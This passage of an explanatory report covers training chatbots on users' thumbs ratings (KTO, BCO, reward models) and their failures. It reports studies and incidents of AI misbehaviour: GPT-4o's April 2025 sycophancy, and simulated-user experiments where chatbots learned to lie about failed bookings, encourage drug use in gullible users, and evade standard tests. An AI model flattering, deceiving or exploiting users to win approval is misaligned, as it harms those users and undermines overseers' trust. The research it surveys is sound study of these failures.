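KTO can also go too far when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives B ten times the probability of A. With β = 1, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds for A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so B remains more than six times as likely as A. With equal weights, KTO keeps raising A's probability relative to B's. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because DPO can leave the less popular answer more likely. But DPO's result is also what we would expect from combining weak evidence with a strong prior. KTO resembles Advise here, where a steady majority eventually makes the policy always choose its preferred action. Ethayarajh and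 colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### How KTO compared with pairs in 2024

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split pairs of replies, treating the preferred reply as liked and the other as disliked. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-scored replies. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

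| Training | Maths word problems | Hard reasoning | General knowledge | Coding | Questions in many languages | Open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO on both replies | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO on one reply per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

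KTO did much better than DPO at maths and reasoning, and about the same on general knowledge and coding. It kept most of its advantage when trained on only one of the two replies to each prompt, which halved the data. In another test, a KTO model still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the liked replies. Human judges preferred KTO's replies to those in a reference dataset in 72.9% of 214 cases, and DPO's in 62.1%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was smaller (65.2% against 60.0%) and not statistically significant.

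These results were impressive, since a single label seems to contain less information than a comparison. But KTO may have beaten a poorly tuned version of DPO, which gained almost nothing in the table and got worse at reasoning. Within months, a separate group found the opposite result.

### Thumbs as a classification task

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as ordinary yes-or-no classification. Its method, BCO, predicts from the log ratio whether a user liked a reply. Let r = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which now includes β. The predicted probability of a thumbs-up is σ(r − δ), where δ is a shift. The loss is −ln σ(r − δ) for a liked reply and −w ln σ(δ − r) for a disliked one, where the weight w depends on the prompt.

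Jung and colleagues justify this by proving that the loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. For a pair with a liked reply at r = 2 and a disliked one at r = 0, the DPO loss is −ln σ(2 − 0) = 0.13. The two classification losses add up to 0.82 without a shift and 0.63 with δ = 1, halfway between the two r values, so the shift brings the bound closer to the DPO loss. They therefore set δ to the midpoint between the average r of the liked replies and the average r of the disliked ones. Lowering the bound tends to lower the DPO loss too, even though no one has compared two replies.

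The weight w corrects for some kinds of prompts getting more thumbs-up than others. Suppose a chatbot writes good letters and poor code. Most of its thumbs-up are then for letters and most of its thumbs-down are for code, so it may learn to avoid anything that looks like code instead of learning what good code looks like. To prevent this, a small classifier estimates the probability of a thumbs-up from the prompt alone. If that probability is 80% for letters and 20% for code, a thumbs-down on a letter gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a thumbs-down on code gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

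On one dataset of paired replies, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved the model only about half as much as DPO, while BCO's loss with the shift did about as well as DPO. To imitate real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, they took replies with helpfulness scores and counted the top score as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. A small model trained on these labels with the plain classification loss beat GPT-3.5 in 12.2% of comparisons. Adding the shift alone raised this to 13.8%, adding the prompt weights alone raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. The gains are small, and GPT-4 was the only judge.

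BCO responds much more strongly to surprising labels than KTO does. For a liked reply with r − δ = −5, its classification loss pushes with a strength of 0.993, about 150 times as hard as KTO would at the same distance from its reference point. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) counts this as an advantage, because the model still learns from replies it finds hard. But surprising labels that are wrong also push at nearly full strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues had tried a similar logarithmic value function in KTO, and it lowered the maths score by 11.0 points and the reasoning score by 9.4. That version lacked BCO's shift and prompt weights, so it doesn't test BCO directly, but it suggests that the better choice depends on how noisy the labels are.

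### The same product as in Advise

Jung and colleagues don't mention Advise, but their loss leads to the same kind of formula. A classifier trained this way does best when its prediction equals the real share of thumbs-up. If a fraction p of users like a reply, the loss is lowest when σ(r − δ) = p, which means r − δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting the definition of r and dropping the factor that is the same for every reply gives

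π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Advise multiplies π_R by (C/(1 − C))^Δ. Here the odds of a thumbs-up replace C/(1 − C), and 1/β replaces Δ. The match is close because, if users recognize a good reply with probability C, its odds of a thumbs-up are exactly C/(1 − C). The prompt weights don't change this, since they multiply the odds of every reply to a prompt by the same factor. A real model will only approximate the formula, because BCO uses one δ for all prompts and training normally stops long before the loss reaches its minimum.

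Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, aim for a gentler product. They train the model to reproduce the distribution of liked replies, which amounts to

π(y) = π_ref(y) × p/α,

where α is the share of the reference model's replies that users like. The table compares the two formulas for a prompt with three possible replies.

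| Reply | Reference model | Chance of thumbs-up | Reference × chance (Takahashi) | Reference × odds (BCO, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.453 | 0.686 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.029 |

Since p can't exceed 1, no reply can become more than 1/α times as likely as it was. When α is one half, approval can at most double a reply's probability, the same limit as for praise in the per-action version of Advise. At β = 1, this product is also the target for the robots of Amin and colleagues when they are conditioned on a "positive" action. The target is modest, because a model that reproduces liked replies will still give the barely acceptable ones.

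Takahashi and colleagues prove that their method converges to the distribution of liked replies as the data grows, without any assumption about how people form preferences. They criticize DPO and KTO for relying on such assumptions. However, they assume that α is the same for every prompt, which the example of letters and code contradicts.

β matters much more in BCO's formula. Jung and colleagues set it to 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power. Reply B's odds of 4 then become a factor of about a million, the same as ten net "right" labels would give at C = 0.8. But because p is a share, more ratings with the same split don't raise the odds, just as in Deep Policy Shaping.

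### Fitting a reward model first

KTO, BCO and the method of Takahashi and colleagues train the language model directly on the replies that users rated. The alternative is to train a separate reward model to predict the user's reaction, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Meta with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message.

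Chatbot users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart, using a million replies, 10% of which had hearts. They labeled replies without a heart as 0. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, so the model was useful for judging a new version before release.

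They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a weighted combination of three scores: helpfulness with weight 0.7, safety with weight 0.3, and predicted hearts with weight 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, and training favoured the one with the highest combined score. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave hearts to about 0.100% of messages when the weight on hearts was 0, 0.110% when it was 0.1 (9.7% more), and 0.128% when it was 0.3 (28% more).

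The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. The calculation assumes that every prompt is independent, but one user may have sent many, so the true uncertainty is larger and the smaller gain may not be real. The larger gain is much more certain, but it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score, compared with 4% for the smaller weight. The most heavily trained version also began to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving.

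In theory, reading a thumb as a label and reading it as a reward can produce the same policy, as long as no reply gets credit for later thumbs. If training maximizes a reward R(y) and penalizes distance from the reference model with strength β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β). This is BCO's formula when the reward is the logarithm of the odds of a thumbs-up.

In practice, KTO and BCO train a model on replies that users saw, whereas a model trained against a reward model writes new replies. Training will favor the ones that the reward model scores too high, since no user rates them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about a chat model in production, reports that models predicting thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct target for this kind of training. One reason was that the ratio of positive to negative thumbs differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and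 image generation, so the reward model could score a reply by recognizing the type of conversation. BCO's prompt weights address the same problem. The chat model's developers kept the thumbs predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

Training on new replies generally works better than training on a fixed set. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that this advantage doesn't depend on the replies being new. They changed DPO, KTO and a reinforcement learning method to select training data in a way that mimics how people perceive probabilities. They report that the changed versions, trained on stored data, can match versions that generate new replies while running up to six times faster. If this holds up, developers could get most of the benefit of training on new replies from stored thumbs, without a reward model for the chatbot to exploit.

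### Single labels against pairs since 2025

Unlike thumbs ratings, comparisons between two replies cancel out what the replies share, such as the user's strictness or the question's difficulty. A strict user may reject almost everything and a lenient one may approve almost everything, yet both can agree on which of two replies is better. But a comparison always produces a winner, even when both replies are wrong, whereas with thumbs, users can give both a thumbs-down.

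Newer comparisons haven't found a consistent winner. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. They gave KTO the same pairs as DPO, split into single labels. In one test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned from people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary, for each choice of training data. Fine-tuning here means training on example summaries before any feedback.

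| Training data | DPO (pairs) | KTO (single labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit preferences, no fine-tuning | 58.1 | 41.0 |
| Reddit preferences after fine-tuning on Reddit | 38.3 | 51.1 |
| Reddit preferences after fine-tuning on both | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Reddit preferences after fine-tuning on news | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| News examples and preferences made with a larger model | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Each method scores clearly higher in two rows, and they tie in one. The choice of data changed either method's score by about 40 points, far more than the choice between pairs and single labels did in any row. Fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries, without preference training, scored 83.4, as good as the best KTO result. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a model adapts to the new domain often matters more than the training objective. Their judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time on a question-answering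 task, about as often as people agreed with each other.

DPO and KTO perform even more similarly on code. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used both to train models on programs from the same pool, where a program was good if it passed its tests and bad if it failed. The DPO and KTO variants differed by at most 0.012 on any of seven measures. These labels are nearly flawless, so KTO's tolerance of noise helps little.

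Researchers have also applied single-label training to other kinds of models and combined ideas from it with pair training. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapted KTO to a language model that refines a whole text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. It reports win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two test sets, as scored by an automatic judge. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the pairs but measures each reply against a reference point, as KTO does. According to the paper, ordinary pair training treats the chosen and rejected replies alike, which is a poor fit when one kind of label is rarer or less reliable.

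None of these comparisons used thumbs from real users. The researchers made their labels from pairs, scores or test results, so the labels were cleaner and more evenly split between liked and disliked than the thumbs a chatbot collects. Splitting pairs into single labels seems to lose little, and sometimes nothing, on the tasks tried so far. Whether training on a million real thumbs works as well as training on a million careful comparisons is still an open question. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially if one kind of label is much rarer, and DPO when a developer has pairs with few errors and contradictions.

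## What goes wrong when models are trained on users' thumbs?

Advise assumes that a trainer comments at random moments, judges the move just made, and makes mistakes at a constant rate. But chatbot users choose when to click, may be rating a whole conversation, and often make the same mistakes, such as approving a reply because it agrees with them.

### Who clicks

Most people never click a thumb. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 from the first three and a half months after it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Only 31% of users clicked a thumb. About 2% of the chatbot's messages got a thumbs-up and about 2% a thumbs-down, so the feedback likelihood L was roughly 0.04.

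If clicks came at random, a low L would only slow learning, but some users click more readily than others. *Working with AI* (2025), which uses thumbs from Microsoft's Copilot, warns that for this reason thumbs may not show how well the AI does on different tasks. Suppose a chatbot succeeds 80% of the time at both letters and code. Letter writers click on 4% of replies, whether satisfied or not, so 80% of their thumbs are positive. Programmers click on 4% of the failures but only 1% of the successes, so half of their thumbs are negative. A developer who judged by the thumbs alone would conclude that the chatbot is much worse at code.

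Some people also try to mislead the chatbot. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the BlenderBot 3 conversations as adversarial because a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages in each, but they suspect that much of the feedback in these conversations was sincere.

### Do other people agree with the thumbs?

Xu and colleagues had three paid crowdworkers judge each message in a sample of the chatbot's messages, and took the majority verdict. Users who clicked thumbs-down could also give a reason.

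| What the user did | Share of messages the crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Clicked thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| Didn't click | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

The crowdworkers approved of about 49% of the disliked messages when we weight the reasons by how often users gave them. Compared with a message nobody rated, a thumbs-up multiplies the odds that a message is good by only 1.8, while a thumbs-down divides them by about 5, so a single consistency C can't describe both. A "good" is more informative in Pac-Man because only one move is best, but most of a chatbot's replies are acceptable, so praise adds little information.

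The crowdworkers are not a perfect standard. They didn't know what the user wanted, so some of the disagreement may be their mistake.

### What people approve of

Users may approve of a chatbot's response because it did something it shouldn't have. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback that people write in their next message, such as "great job" or "that's wrong", instead of clicking a thumb button. Their data came from WildChat, where people used GPT models free in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS, where people tested and compared models. Praise was rare in both. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising a model for not refusing an inappropriate request.

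Even identifying this feedback is hard. When two of the researchers judged whether messages contained feedback, their Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the exact type of feedback, kappa was 0.60.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models with KTO, the single-label method, to favour replies that users had praised and avoid replies that users had criticized. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate a stronger model's answers to randomly chosen prompts. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

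| Model and test | Before training | KTO on LMSYS feedback | KTO on WildChat feedback | Imitating a stronger model (WildChat prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 | 6.19 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 | 5.96 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 | 56.2 |

The feedback helped Mistral, which started out weak, but made Vicuna worse at the harder requests. Part of the noise probably came from the program that detected the feedback. It found only 36% of the feedback in conversations the researchers had labelled in full, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Clicked thumbs don't have this problem, so training on them may work better than these results suggest.

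Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave higher ratings to some conversations that may have harmed them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that go against their values. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

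Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief still had above-average ratings. Ratings were far below average when users had sent a message the chatbot wrote or acted on its judgment, and the transcript showed signs of regret. People can only mark down a mistake they have noticed. But these users chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply, so the data don't show that the harmful part of a conversation earned the thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also treat each thumb as a rating of the whole conversation, whereas a label in Advise refers to one action.

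### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update made GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI rolled it out over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to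 limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The posts establish that OpenAI added the thumbs signal and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but not that one caused the other. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change, though beneficial alone, "may have played a part". It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that this was common. Neither post reports training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the cause directly.

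The explanation is plausible, because changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.2 more than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering reply scores 0.3 more on thumbs. If thumbs have half the weight of the main signal, the flattering reply gains 0.15 and the frank reply still has the higher total. If the update adds a second signal with the same weight and bias, the flattering reply gains 0.30 and has the higher total.

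Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests (comparisons between versions on live users) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt "slightly off". Testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

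If users click thumbs-up for flattery, training on thumbs produces flattery, and an A/B test that counts thumbs will then show an improvement. OpenAI lists thumbs among the measures it uses in A/B tests.

In the first post, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and change its training to steer models away from sycophancy. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs, which it still described as often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The BlenderBot 3 data fit that claim better than they would fit a similar claim about thumbs-up.

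### How much sycophancy comes from feedback?

Later research suggests that human feedback is often not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Separate tests checked whether a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, repeated the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

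The models were already sycophantic after learning from example answers, the stage before preference training. Their sycophancy scores were then at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3, for example, agreed with the user's opinions 71.6% of the time after learning to predict text, 79.6% after the example answers, and 81.8% after preference training. The rate then rose to 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

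These models didn't learn from users' thumbs, so the results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The previous version of GPT-4o had also gone through the earlier stages of training but gave more balanced replies, so something in the update must have made the difference. But removing thumbs from training would probably leave much of the sycophancy in place. According to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), when models talk to the person whose actions they are judging, they still leave out between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the criticisms they make when judging the case independently.

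### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Experiments can isolate the effect of training on thumbs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on clicks from users simulated by another language model, in four settings. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and the researchers used KTO to update it on the conversations with the most positive and most negative feedback. The next round began with the updated chatbot.

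| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after the user tried it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

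The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a description of each user that portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

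Having mostly sensible users doesn't prevent this, because the description is part of the prompt and therefore part of the state. If the chatbot knew nothing about its users, a reply that encouraged drug use would get about 2% approval, and training would suppress it. But when the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, approval is near zero in one and very high in the other, and training adjusts its replies to each group separately.

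The researchers tried two remedies:

- They added ordinary safety examples to every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little.
- They had another model veto harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in several settings, but no version of the veto worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged people from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

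Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples sometimes improved the scores without making the chatbot less harmful to gameable users.

The simulated users are much easier to manipulate than real ones, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They didn't test real people because it would have been costly and ethically difficult. The experiments show that models learn to find and exploit users' weaknesses when they exist, but not how many real users have them.

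### Why more thumbs don't help

These mistakes are all biased in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain, as with the Pac-Man move that 60% of trainers wrongly approve.

In the therapy setting, the thumb itself was wrong, and training treated it as a score to maximize. Each conversation had just one reply, so the model had no later praise to collect, unlike the agent that circled in the corridor.

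Repeating the training makes this much worse. Suppose that when a booking fails, users approve of an honest message 30% of the time and of a false "your trip is booked" 90% of the time, and the chatbot initially lies in 1% of cases. The formula for BCO, the classification method from the previous section, multiplies the odds of lying by the odds of approval for the lie divided by the odds of approval for the honest message, which is 9/0.43, or 21 (with β = 1). After one round, the chatbot lies 18% of the time. If each round uses the previous round's chatbot as its reference model, the rate rises to 82% after the second round and 99% after the third. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, but a few rounds can be enough to turn a rare lie into the usual response.

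Reading each thumb as a label wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because an Advise agent that counted these thumbs would also learn to prefer the lie. In Pac-Man, the game's own reward eventually corrects a bad label, but the traveller discovers the missing ticket long after clicking, and that discovery is never added to the training data.

Unlike a Pac-Man agent, a chatbot can also change how accurately its trainer judges it. Advise treats C as a fixed property of the trainer. But a user who judges honest replies well may approve every convincing lie, so as the chatbot learns to lie, C can fall while the approval rate rises.

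### Possible remedies

Xu and colleagues tried to remove unreliable users by training a model to predict thumbs and discarding feedback from users who disagreed with its predictions too often. This raised a reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on judgments from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%, even though there were only about 23,000 of these judgments and about 94,000 thumbs. The comparison favours the paid judgments, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. Training on both the cleaned thumbs and the paid judgments gave 89.2%.

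This kind of filtering removes people who disagree with the majority. That screens out pranksters, but if most users like flattery, it also removes the few who object to it.

Thumbs can still improve a model when other judgments back them up. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of the chatbot directly on the thumbs, its replies scored 85.1% on their default reward model, up from 83.3%. They then trained a reward model on the thumbs and used it to label all the replies, which raised the score to 89.5%. Using a reward model trained on thumbs, paid judgments and safety data gave 90.4%, and a second round gave 94.5%. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of the full-sized new chatbot's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one.

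Asking users what went wrong may help more than counting their clicks, because a bare thumbs-down doesn't identify the problem. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) responded to the 2025 study of written feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, where they had models revise replies that users had criticized. Seeing the criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures are uncertain because a language model judged the fixes, and its verdicts on real conversations matched a person's poorly (a kappa of 0.24).

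Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a criticism is often valid only for the person who made it. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't bad for everyone. They had a language model decide which criticisms should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it chose 47.9%. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%. It seems sensible to leave user-specific criticisms out of general training, though they may still be useful for personalization.

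Automatic judges can fail to recognize when user feedback has improved a response. When only the revision based on feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model preferred it 34% of the time if the large model had written the revisions and 54% of the time if the small one had. A developer who relies on such a judge to decide whether user feedback helps may therefore reject real improvements.

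Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o when the automated tests detected no problem, which is some evidence for expert review. But the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and one case doesn't show how often such testers raise false alarms. Asking users for their opinion after they have acted on a reply would address the problem more directly. The low ratings from Claude users who expressed regret suggest that later judgments would differ from immediate ones, though they haven't been tested as a training signal.

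Developers can also keep thumbs out of training and use them to find problems. The Claude study did this by having a separate model classify rated conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* likewise used predicted thumbs only to rank replies. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training, now alongside examples that models generate from written principles.

Developers looking for problems also have to read the conversations that users liked. If they read only those rated thumbs-down, they would find failed code and wrong answers but miss most of the conversations in which misinformed users were pleased with the answer.
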